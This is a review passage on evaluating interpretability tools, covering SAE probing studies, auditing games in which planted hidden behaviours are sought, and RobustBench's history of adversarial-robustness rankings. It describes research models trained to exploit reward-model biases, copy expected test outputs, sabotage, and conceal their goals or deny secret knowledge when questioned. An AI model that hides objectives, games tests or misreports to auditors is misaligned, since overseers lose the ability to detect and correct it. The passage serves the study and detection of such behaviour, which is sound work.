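The win rates come from a separate comparison. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues' own probes looked only at the last token and beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. When they switched to highest values, the SAE win rate rose to 19.6%. But now only the SAE probes could see the whole text. The team added an ordinary probe that learns how much weight to give each token,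 and the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%. These percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, so a handful of datasets probably accounts for the changes. (The paper mentions 60 datasets for this experiment, and the difference may be ties.)

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post about the study, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels write that they wanted SAEs to outperform simpler methods, but several promising results disappeared when they built stronger baselines. Newer SAE designs didn't help significantly, although they reconstruct activations better than older ones.

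### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an informal account of testing SAEs on harmful intent (requests for help with something harmful). The team had more reason than most to hope for a good result, because it had trained and released Gemma Scope. They reasoned that if SAEs would one day serve ambitious goals such as detecting deception, the tools should already make something new possible.

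The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from the HarmBench collection with harmless ones from Alpaca. They also included harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks and harmful-looking requests made innocent, for example by asking only how many words they contain. The 3,850 examples in the final test came from other datasets and used other jailbreaks and other ways of making requests innocent, so a probe that had learned only the style of the training data would fail.

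A linear probe on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B scored an AUROC of 1.0 on new examples of the familiar kind and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE latent did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

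Part of the problem is that SAEs discard information. A linear probe trained on the original SAEs' reconstructions lost 0.002 on familiar test data but 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The team lists other possible causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAE's versions of those concepts may be impure, or accidental patterns in the data may have latents as clear as those for the real signal. The first would be a problem with the whole approach, while better training might fix impure or missing latents. The experiment doesn't show which of these causes contributed.

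A baseline score of 0.999 also leaves almost no room for improvement, so SAEs could at best have essentially matched it. A harder task might have been more informative, though it is hard to argue for one when SAEs did clearly worse than the baseline on this one.

SAEs did help the team prepare the experiment. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and the team found that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. They doubt they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, but Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and looking at where it responded most.

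Smith and colleagues deprioritized fundamental SAE research. They turned to comparing models with one another, and to studying models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. They describe the probing result as disheartening but not enough to justify the change alone. They were persuaded by its combination with other negative results, including AxBench and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and with known faults such as absorption. (The two probing studies aren't fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.) The team argues that if SAEs were a great step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat baselines.

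They still expect SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. They recommend that SAE researchers focus less on reconstruction and sparsity and more on specific faults, with Matryoshka SAEs as a good example.

### Are SAEs for discovery or for use?

Many defenders of SAEs think the main promise of SAEs is to reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. They argue that tests for harmful intent can't measure this ability because the concept is chosen in advance.

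A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's post makes this argument in more detail, saying that even an SAE that had found every feature of the model exactly could lose to an ordinary probe. The model may not represent the concept as a direction at the one layer the study used for all tasks, or the concept may combine many features when the SAE probe is allowed only a few. An ordinary probe can still work in both cases by combining many weak clues. Another participant agrees that using one layer somewhat favours ordinary probes but doubts that it made much difference.

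Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind SHIFT, the debiasing method that SAEBench automates, thinks DeepMind's experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts. If they don't, in his view, even perfect SAEs wouldn't help, and the result counts against interpretability more broadly rather than SAEs in particular. Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the benchmark's. An SAE that captured the model's concept would then score lower than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, even though the SAE would describe the model better. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it is about to refuse.

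These arguments seem right that losing to a linear probe doesn't prove an SAE's latents are wrong. But they are weaker against AxBench, where SAEs steered badly even though the concepts came from descriptions of their own latents. AxBench attributes this to bad descriptions, but those are a problem for discovery too, since somebody exploring an unfamiliar model has little else to go by.

A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that a tool defended on practical grounds should work on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. They said that nearly matching the linear probe would have been good enough, but such a large gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. They consider discovery the most promising use of SAEs but aren't sure it should be the field's central focus.

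Marks doesn't base his case on discovery either, since he estimates that unexpected findings account for only about 35% of the value of interpretability. He sees more value in controlling a model's behavior when no data isolate the unwanted part. In the professions task, a person using SHIFT can remove latents about gender without any gender labels. SAEBench's automated version uses gender labels to pick the latents, so it doesn't test this advantage. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, which makes the original demonstration less impressive.

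The case for using SAEs for discovery needs separate evidence. The strongest claim, that SAEs provide a complete list of the model's concepts, looks doubtful because three of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on artificial data recovered less than a tenth of the known features. A weaker claim is that even an incomplete list can suggest ideas worth checking, as clustering does in ordinary data analysis. The question marks in DeepMind's dataset are a good example.

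Even the weaker claim requires a comparison with other ways of getting ideas, such as reading the data or questioning the model. Kantamneni and Engels found SAEs considerably more convenient than their baseline for spotting faults in datasets, partly because Neuronpedia already has descriptions of the SAE features. They also suspect that their baseline would miss a fault that is only the second or third most important pattern in the data. They propose testing whether people with SAEs get further than people without them when given a short time to investigate a problem. Such a test has to hide from the investigators something that the organisers know is there, which is why researchers plant hidden behaviours in models.

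## Do interpretability tools help find hidden behaviours in a model?

Researchers train a language model to have a secret behaviour, goal or piece of knowledge, then ask people or AI agents who know nothing about the training to find it. Such a model is called a *model organism*, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology. Because the researchers know what they planted, they have a ground truth that ordinary models lack. InterpBench provides ground truth for circuits in a similar way, but the researchers who train a model organism choose only what the model does, not which components do it.

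The baseline for finding hidden behaviours is to prompt the model and read its responses. Tools that use only a model's inputs and outputs are called *black-box*, and tools that read or change its activations are called *white-box*. A white-box tool is worth using if investigators who have it find hidden behaviours more often than investigators who can only send prompts.

### The first auditing game

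The best-known contest, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), used human investigators. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Anthropic later repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and published the result as *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism*.

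The model was first trained on synthetic documents describing 52 reward-model biases, by Anthropic's count, such as supposedly scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. It then practised exploiting some of these biases, and finally learned not to reveal its goal when questioned. After training, it also exploited biases that it had read about but never practised exploiting, so it had apparently learned the general goal of doing whatever reward models score highly, rather than a list of separate habits.

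Four teams investigated the model for up to three days. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the goal, one in about 90 minutes. The fourth could only send prompts and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included inspecting SAE latents, searching the training data and prompting the model in unusual ways.

This shows that SAEs can contribute to a successful audit, but not how much they add. The team that failed lacked both the SAEs and the training data, so we can't attribute its failure to either one. The data also included documents that explicitly describe the biases, so a good text search could have been enough. Auditors from outside a company rarely have such data. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) note in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* that these auditors generally get only black-box access to models before release.

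### AuditBench

Human players can't repeat the game once they know the answer, and one model with four teams is a small sample. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with an AI agent and the single model with 56 models, each of which has one of 14 behaviours. These include flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that passes the tests for an impossible problem by copying in the expected results.

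The team planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, and others on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which somebody observed it. Many of these models readily confessed when asked, so the team trained them not to. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught them to imitate answers with the confessions removed, while Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) also penalised the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gave 56 models.

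The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it has one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it makes ten guesses, and the run succeeds if another language model judges that any of them describes the planted behaviour. The team ran this 16 times for each model and set-up. Most of the tools need a word of explanation:

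- **Prefilling:** The agent writes the first words of the target's answer, and the target continues from there.
- **User persona sampling:** The target writes the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- **Text completion:** The target continues a plain text outside any conversation.
- **Scaffolded versions:** A second language model writes many varied prompts for one of these three tools, runs them all and returns the results.
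- **Petri:** The agent reads summaries of conversations in which an automated auditor tried out many scenarios on the target.
- **Logit lens:** The code applies the matrix that normally turns final activations into logits to an earlier layer, which shows the tokens that the activation favours there.
- **Activation oracle:** A language model trained for the purpose describes an activation in words.
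- **Steering:** The added direction is meant to make the target more honest or more likely to confess.

An SAE tool, which lists active latents with their descriptions, completes the set. These are the success rates over all 56 models:

| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
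| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Activation oracles and steering towards confession were the best white-box tools, and each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. How much the white-box tools helped depended on the training. The last column gives the average change in success rate for the five white-box set-ups, compared with chat alone:

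| Behaviour planted with | Confessions suppressed with | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 |
| Demonstrations | SFT | within 1 point of zero |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Demonstrations | KTO | −3.8 |

The four groups are the same size, so the average white-box effect over the whole benchmark is within half a point of zero. Honesty steering accounts for much of this result, and the other four white-box set-ups average about 3 points above chat alone. The scaffolded tools have a similar weakness, since scaffolded text completion succeeded on more than 80% of runs with the document-trained models but only about 31% with the others.

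SAEs did help in particular cases. For example, one document-trained model had a hidden scepticism about AI regulation that appeared when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, because latents about regulation and criticism of governments gave it something to ask about. But on the same model, it found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded prefilling.

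Sheshadri and colleagues also find that tools which reveal useful evidence don't necessarily help the agent, which they call the *tool-to-agent gap*. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. On the model that copies in test results, the SAE tool returned a latent for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which is close to the answer, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

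A more capable investigator might close some of this gap, so the low scores for SAEs partly reflect who was using them. The scoring also ignores false alarms, so nine wrong guesses don't lower the score if the tenth is right. False alarms do matter to an auditor who has to decide whether to release a model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models for this or a similar reason. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and flagged neither of the two harmless ones, but five models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

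### Narrower secrets

White-box tools look better when the investigator already knows what kind of secret to look for. Cywiński and colleagues trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One gives hints about a secret word, another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, and the third gives advice suited to a woman (or a man). The auditor, a smaller language model, is told which kind of secret the model has. It gets one guess at the word or the user's gender, and five at the instruction.

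On ordinary questions, output from the logit lens or an SAE improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same output from the original model, before the secret training, did not help, except slightly with the encoded instruction, so the useful information came from the planted knowledge. This control is better evidence than a few striking latents would be.

When the auditor asked for the secret directly, the best black-box methods did much better. Prefilling and user persona sampling succeeded more than 90% of the time on the instruction and on gender, but hardly any method worked on the secret word. White-box tools gave smaller gains over the baseline. The team suggests that a model can refuse a direct request without activating the secret, which leaves nothing in the activations for these tools to find.

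Black-box methods win when a model can be induced to say what it is hiding. Training might prevent that, so they may not always win. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule that depends on one to four of ten listed facts. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other facts, and the rest learned no explanation.

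An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, along with the output of one tool, and had to predict its other decisions. These are its accuracies in per cent:

| Additional information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
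| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

If a model's explanations of its own behaviour are truthful, asking it directly is the best way to find hidden behaviours. Otherwise, gradients help a little. RelP, a gradient-based method also tested on MIB, adds 4 to 5 points, while SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing give no reliable improvement.

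Zhong and colleagues also looked at why the tools differed. Gradients measure how strongly the decision depends on each fact, whereas most of the other tools' outputs mainly reflect which facts appear in the prompt. Scores from gradient methods distinguished the facts in the rule from the rest with an AUROC above 0.79. Scores from SAE latents were at chance, about 0.5. This failure comes from the tool rather than the tool-to-agent gap, because even a more capable agent could have done little with those scores.

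Even the success of RelP is modest. A program that uses only the ten decisions, and takes a vote among decision trees that fit them, scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. That is nearly as good as RelP when explanations are false. The program has an advantage because it is built on the correct assumption that the rule is a decision tree, but it uses no information from inside the model.

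### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

The main objection to all these tests is that researchers plant a behaviour through brief training on one topic, while an unwanted behaviour in a real model would emerge from long and varied training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a finding by Minder and colleagues (2025) that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A tool might therefore find traces of the training rather than the behaviour. Cywiński and colleagues had this problem in an earlier draft, where white-box tools worked unrealistically well on the secret-word models. They retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated chat data.

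Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the objection by planting the same behaviour in different ways. They made 61 models with about a billion parameters each. The planted behaviours are harmless: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. The team adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, because a behaviour that appears more often might be easier to find.

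The most realistic version rewrote part of the data that the original developers had used in one stage of training, as if the behaviour had been there all along. This stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The team also made a further 96 models by *distillation*, in which a different model learns the behaviour by imitating the answers of one that already has it. These are the average accuracies with an activation oracle:

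| Origin of the behaviour | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Rewritten original training data | 10.8% |
| Distilled, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distilled, teacher trained afterwards with DPO | 6.0% |

These large differences between models that behave alike support the objection. But the ranking of training methods changed with the behaviour, the base model and the tool. Mixing in unrelated data, the usual remedy, was also unreliable. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the behaviour clearly harder to find in two cases, made it clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four.

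The main results in this study also rely on comparing a model's activations with those of the model it came from, which a real auditor may not have. The tools did worse without that comparison. *Model diffing* methods in general need such a reference model, including the two new ones that *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests on AuditBench. Szablewski and colleagues got so little valid signal from SAEs that they left SAEs out of their main results.

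But realistic training doesn't always make a behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, note that narrow training can also damage a model, for example by making its chat answers repetitive. In 19 of the models from the *Lottery* study, they found that the logit lens revealed more about the planted behaviour when a model had kept more of its general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). They then trained 163 models with biases in medical reasoning. Among models biased by race, a related tool revealed more in those with better medical knowledge, but among models biased by gender, it revealed less in those with better chat quality.

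They propose to repair such models by averaging their weights with the original ones:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{original} + q\,W_{trained}.$$

One model learned to prefer aggressive treatment for young patients. Its bias was about as strong at $q = 0.8$ as at $q = 1$, while its other abilities moved back towards those of the original model. At $q = 0.6$ or below, the bias became too weak. The method takes little compute, but resemblance to the original model is only a proxy for resemblance to a model that acquired the behaviour naturally.

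One reply to the objection is that failure is still informative. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which struggle with a simple planted rule are unlikely to solve harder problems in real models. This is persuasive only if the planted rule is easier for the tool. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with DPO, which recovered much of their chat quality, and the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This correlation doesn't show that the logit lens would beat the baseline on undamaged models, but it does make the failure on the original models weaker evidence against the logit lens than it seemed.

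The more practical reply is to plant each behaviour in many ways and trust only the tools that work on most of them, as both AuditBench and the *Lottery* study recommend. No white-box tool has done well by that standard. There is also some evidence that methods developed on planted behaviours can find natural ones. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that an agent which found 7 of 10 planted behaviours also found behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including a drift in conversations towards what the company calls "spiritual bliss". But that agent worked by holding hundreds of conversations, so its success is evidence for auditing games, not for interpretability tools.

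## What did leaderboards do for research on adversarial robustness?

Interpretability benchmarks are too new to show what a ranking does to a field over many years. Researchers in adversarial robustness, who try to build classifiers that small, deliberate changes to the input can't fool, have had a public ranking since 2020. Before that, they mostly tested their own defences, and the scores nearly always fell when others repeated the tests.

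### What robust accuracy measures

A neural network that recognises photographs almost perfectly can fail when somebody changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. A defence is a way of building or training the network to prevent this. The standard score for a defence is *robust accuracy*, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after the worst change the rules allow.

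Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of things, such as deer and trucks. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and under the usual rule none of them may change by more than 8. For a classifier $f$ and $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255\big].$$

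Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value, and the values run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255. An image counts only if no allowed change causes an error.

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 unaltered images right. One automated test finds an allowed change that causes an error on 300 of the 900. Another does so on 250, including 200 that the first test also found. Together the tests cause errors on 350 images, leaving 550 that the classifier gets right under both, so its robust accuracy is at most 55%. Averaging the accuracies from the two tests, 60% and 65%, would give 62.5%, but an attacker would use whichever change works. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) mention in *RobustBench* that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, was criticized for reporting averages of this kind.

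The 55% is only an upper limit, because a third test might break more images. Most published scores are also upper limits, since checking every allowed change is infeasible for large networks. Mathematical proofs can supply a lower limit, but it is often far too low. The two limits are close for one model on RobustBench, with a proof guaranteeing 32.24% and tests giving an upper limit of 32.64%. But that model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

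### Defences that failed when others tested them

Any error caused by an incomplete test makes a defence look stronger than it is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that were claimed to hold up even against an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven of the nine relied on an effect that makes the usual attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. Under each paper's own rules, the team defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

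The six kept an accuracy of 0–9%. The seventh kept 55%, but on handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify. These figures exclude the second defence that some of the papers added to their own. One of the two defences that didn't rely on the effect was *adversarial training*, which trains the network to correctly classify training images that have been altered to cause errors. The version by Madry and colleagues kept 47% on CIFAR-10.

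Carlini and others then published guidelines for testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which advise designing tests for the specific defence. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke many of the newer defences they examined, even though the inventors had tried to follow this advice.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, concluded that advice wasn't enough, because even people who tried to follow it could test a defence badly. They proposed *AutoAttack*, a fixed set of four automated attacks. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to make the model misclassify. The user has no settings to choose, so a bad choice of settings can't weaken the test.

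Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. All but two scored lower than their papers had reported, and 13 scored lower by more than 10 percentage points. Most of the overstatements were therefore fairly small, but nobody could tell from the papers which 13 models had the large ones. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not a definitive one.

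### RobustBench from 2020 to 2026

Croce, Hein and others turned the retests into a public ranking called RobustBench. At launch in late 2020, its main table listed 45 defended CIFAR-10 models and one undefended model, which scored 0%. The best defence scored 65.87%. Four defences scored below 2%, including two from leading conferences that scored 0.28% and 0.26%.

By April 2026, the table had 98 defended models, and the best score was 73.71%. These are the highest scores among the entries from each year, with a separate column for models that trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, going by the ranking's notes:

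| Year of the entry | Best of all entries | Best without added images |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 57.71% |
| 2022 | 65.79% | 58.04% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | – |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 58.09% |

The best score rose by about 22 points in the two years before the ranking and by about 8 points in the four years after it. It is hard to argue from these numbers that the ranking sped up the search for better defences. They don't show that it slowed the search either, since the later points may have been harder to gain. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024.

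The leaderboard helped settle arguments about which defences worked best. In 2021, Croce and colleagues observed that the top entries were still variants of adversarial training. Hundreds of papers had proposed other ideas, but readers could not have learned from those papers alone that none had clearly overtaken it. The project also let anyone download more than 80 of the models. Researchers had previously tried new tests on the same two or three well-known defences, and on one of these the best and second-best tests differed by only 0.03 points. With dozens of models, they could find out whether a new test was better in general.

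### Why the ranking worked

Several earlier attempts failed to become the standard, and their failures help explain why RobustBench succeeded. RobustBench ranks a model only against others tested under the same rule, such as a change to each pixel value of at most 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10, or 4 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. It takes these limits from earlier work, which chose them so that the correct label should stay the same. DEEPSEC, one of the earlier attempts, tested some defences against kinds of change they had not been trained for, and used changes that were too large.

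Higher robust accuracy is also clearly better for a defence, and a better test can only lower the score. Anyone who doubts a score can produce an altered image, and others can check, without making a judgement call, that the change is within the limit and that the classifier gets the image wrong. As Athalye and colleagues point out, one successful attack refutes a defence, whereas its inventor has to show that no attack can succeed. This is difficult for inventors but useful for a public ranking, because errors in the scores can be corrected one at a time.

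Submitting a defence to RobustBench is also easy. Researchers need a public paper and a trained model to share, and the organisers run the test. In the project's documentation, also called *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues show how to load a model and test it in a few lines of code. In their example, a cut-down version of AutoAttack takes 17 seconds on 50 images. An older site, RobustML, had no standard test and relied on volunteers, who examined claims too rarely. Two competitions in 2017 and 2018 had deadlines, so they recorded only the best defences at the time.

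The last condition excludes three kinds of classifier from RobustBench because they often defeat standard tests without being more robust: those that involve randomness, those that solve an optimisation problem for every image, and those that give a test no usable gradient to follow. Croce and colleagues admit that this may bias the ranking, but think reliable scores matter more than accepting every kind of defence.

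For the remaining models, AutoAttack has a built-in warning. One of its four tests uses only the classifier's outputs, while the other three also use its internals and so should do at least as well. If the outputs-only test lowers the score by more than a further 0.2 points, something is probably interfering with the other three. The organisers then mark the score as potentially unreliable and try a *tailored* test, designed for that particular defence. A model whose paper had reported 52.4% prompted this rule. AutoAttack lowered its score to 18.5%, and a simple tailored test lowered it to 7.4%.

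The ranking lists the AutoAttack score next to the lowest score that anyone has found, and orders models by the latter. This matters most near the top. MeanSparse, from 2024, is an addition to existing robust models. The table compares the models with and without it:

| Model | AutoAttack, original | AutoAttack, with MeanSparse | Tailored test, with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, larger model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
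| CIFAR-10, smaller model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

CIFAR-100 has a hundred kinds of object instead of ten, and its scores come from a separate table on RobustBench. By AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse improved all three models by 1–2 points and would be first on both datasets. After the tailored tests, each model scores slightly lower with MeanSparse than without it. The ranking lists no tailored test of the two original CIFAR-10 models, so the comparison may be a little unfair to MeanSparse. Even so, a ranking based only on a fixed test would have shown three improvements that may not exist. Bunzel, who uses only AutoAttack scores, still describes the larger model with MeanSparse as the most robust, at 75.28%.

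### What the ranking cost

Researchers put a large share of their effort into one small task. Of the 186 defended models that Bunzel counted in four of RobustBench's tables, 98 are in the main CIFAR-10 table, and 166 are in tables where attacks can change each colour value only by a limited amount. Entries were even more concentrated in 2021, when the same CIFAR-10 table had 63 of the 101. Researchers have since spread out somewhat, with ImageNet entries growing from 6 to 30, but RobustBench still uses the same three image collections.

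Larger training sets and networks also account for much of the gain since 2020. Among models trained without added images, the best score rose by less than one point between 2020 and 2024. The overall leader is a larger network than the 2020 leader and trained on 300 million synthetic images, thousands of times the number in CIFAR-10's training set. One method, based on a modified loss function, scored 57.09% without added images and 67.73% with 20 million synthetic ones, on networks of roughly similar size.

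People who wanted first place had a strong incentive to add images, so few may have tried hard to win without them. The finding that more data helps this much is a real result, but someone who compared only the top scores could easily credit a new training method with an improvement that came from the data. RobustBench has a column for extra data and notes under the titles to prevent this mistake. However, the column lists the leader as using no extra data because its 300 million added images are synthetic, and only the note mentions them.

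Robust models are less accurate than the best ordinary classifiers on unaltered images. RobustBench shows this only in part, because it lists each ranked model's accuracy on those images but not what the best ordinary classifiers achieve. Bunzel compared the two and found that the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered images right, while the RobustBench leader gets 93.68% and so makes almost 13 times as many mistakes. The ten most robust models trail the best ordinary one by an average of 5.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 13.1 on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100.

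Some of the gap exists because defended models often use older architectures. The 98 CIFAR-10 models trail the best ordinary model by an average of 12.0 points. Bunzel also compared 96 of them with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, and the average gap was 7.6 points. This estimate is rough because more than half of the comparisons use a similar architecture, as no figure was available for the exact one.

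The score is also a doubtful measure of resistance to real threats. An attacker who can change an image at all may have no reason to keep every change tiny. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of the problem, but some said it "looks futuristic". Resistance to tiny deliberate changes also doesn't guarantee resistance to natural ones. In an example from the documentation by Croce and colleagues, an undefended network correctly classified 74.4% of images with heavy artificial fog, while three defended networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption.

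### How defenders reply

Croce and colleagues agree that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in the real world, but they consider resistance to small changes necessary for it, because a classifier that fails under a change nobody can see is unlikely to withstand worse ones. They also found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to be more accurate on related image datasets, and that robust models are useful outside security, for example as a starting point for training on other tasks.

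The usefulness argument is reasonable but would be stronger if the ranking measured those uses directly. The necessity argument is convincing for a filter that people actively try to evade, but less so for a classifier that nobody has a motive to fool, where losing several points of ordinary accuracy is a serious drawback.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues that robustness is worth measuring even without attackers, because it might track progress towards machines that see as people do, which ordinary accuracy misses. Networks that beat people on ordinary images can drop to the level of random guessing after changes that hardly affect a person. The paper adds that people also seem vulnerable to some altered images when they see them only briefly. On this view, a small artificial task is acceptable as long as nobody mistakes the score for a security rating.

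### Why language models are harder to rank

Much of the field has since moved to language models, which lack most of the conditions that helped RobustBench. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that robustness problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for these models. Their co-authors include Carlini and Tramèr, who had spent years showing that published defences didn't work.

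There is no agreed limit on the input, because any text could be an attack and it doesn't have to resemble an original text. In some studies the attacker can even retrain the model. Success can no longer be measured by checking labels either, so somebody has to decide whether an answer is harmful, and researchers usually leave this to another language model. Rando and colleagues report that many of these judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge grades them can get a nearly perfect score while letting through harmful answers that the judge also fails to recognise.

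A model with a higher safety score isn't always better, since a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless. A fair ranking would also need to measure usefulness, but people use language models for so many things that no single accuracy test can cover them all.

A fixed test like AutoAttack is also harder to build for language models. Automated tests find failures better than people do on images, but according to Rando and colleagues, human experts still did better than automated methods on language models. Passing an automated test is therefore weak evidence about a language model's worst case. Because companies update their models without announcing it, two teams may also test different systems under the same name.

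They consider the opposite view, that the field is at last working on real problems and that newer models are visibly harder to misuse. They accept that this may be true of typical attempts at misuse, but say that the worst case has barely improved. By the time they presented the paper at a conference in 2026, they had retitled it *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The new title is stronger than their argument supports, because tests that are too poor to show progress can't show that there is none.

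They recommend that researchers say whether their goal is to demonstrate a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. A convincing demonstration can be enough for the first goal, even if nobody can define the harm precisely. For the second, they want narrow, formal problems with measurable progress, and their example is robustness to small changes in images. They call that problem largely unsolved after a decade of work, which is fair, since the best model on RobustBench still fails on about a quarter of the images. But they think that a field that can't make progress on such a well-defined problem has little hope of making progress on a vaguer one.

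## Is interpretability building the same leaderboard culture?

Rando and colleagues recommend narrow problems with measurable progress, and interpretability researchers have been designing such problems since 2024. Like RobustBench at its launch, MIB has a public ranking, fixed rules and baselines. It also keeps private test sets. These are most of what researchers need for a leaderboard culture, in which they organise their work around a public ranking. But few people have competed so far, and potential competitors disagree about what an interpretability method is for.

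### The 2025 contest on MIB

BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on what happens inside language models, ran a contest on MIB in 2025. BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025) sets out the rules. Teams could submit twice a week from mid-May to 1 August, and the organisers scored every entry on the private test sets. Entries in the circuit track didn't have to cover all 11 combinations of model and task.

Four teams entered ten methods in total, according to the organisers' report by Arad and colleagues. Three teams entered eight methods between them in the circuit track, and the fourth entered two in the causal variable track.

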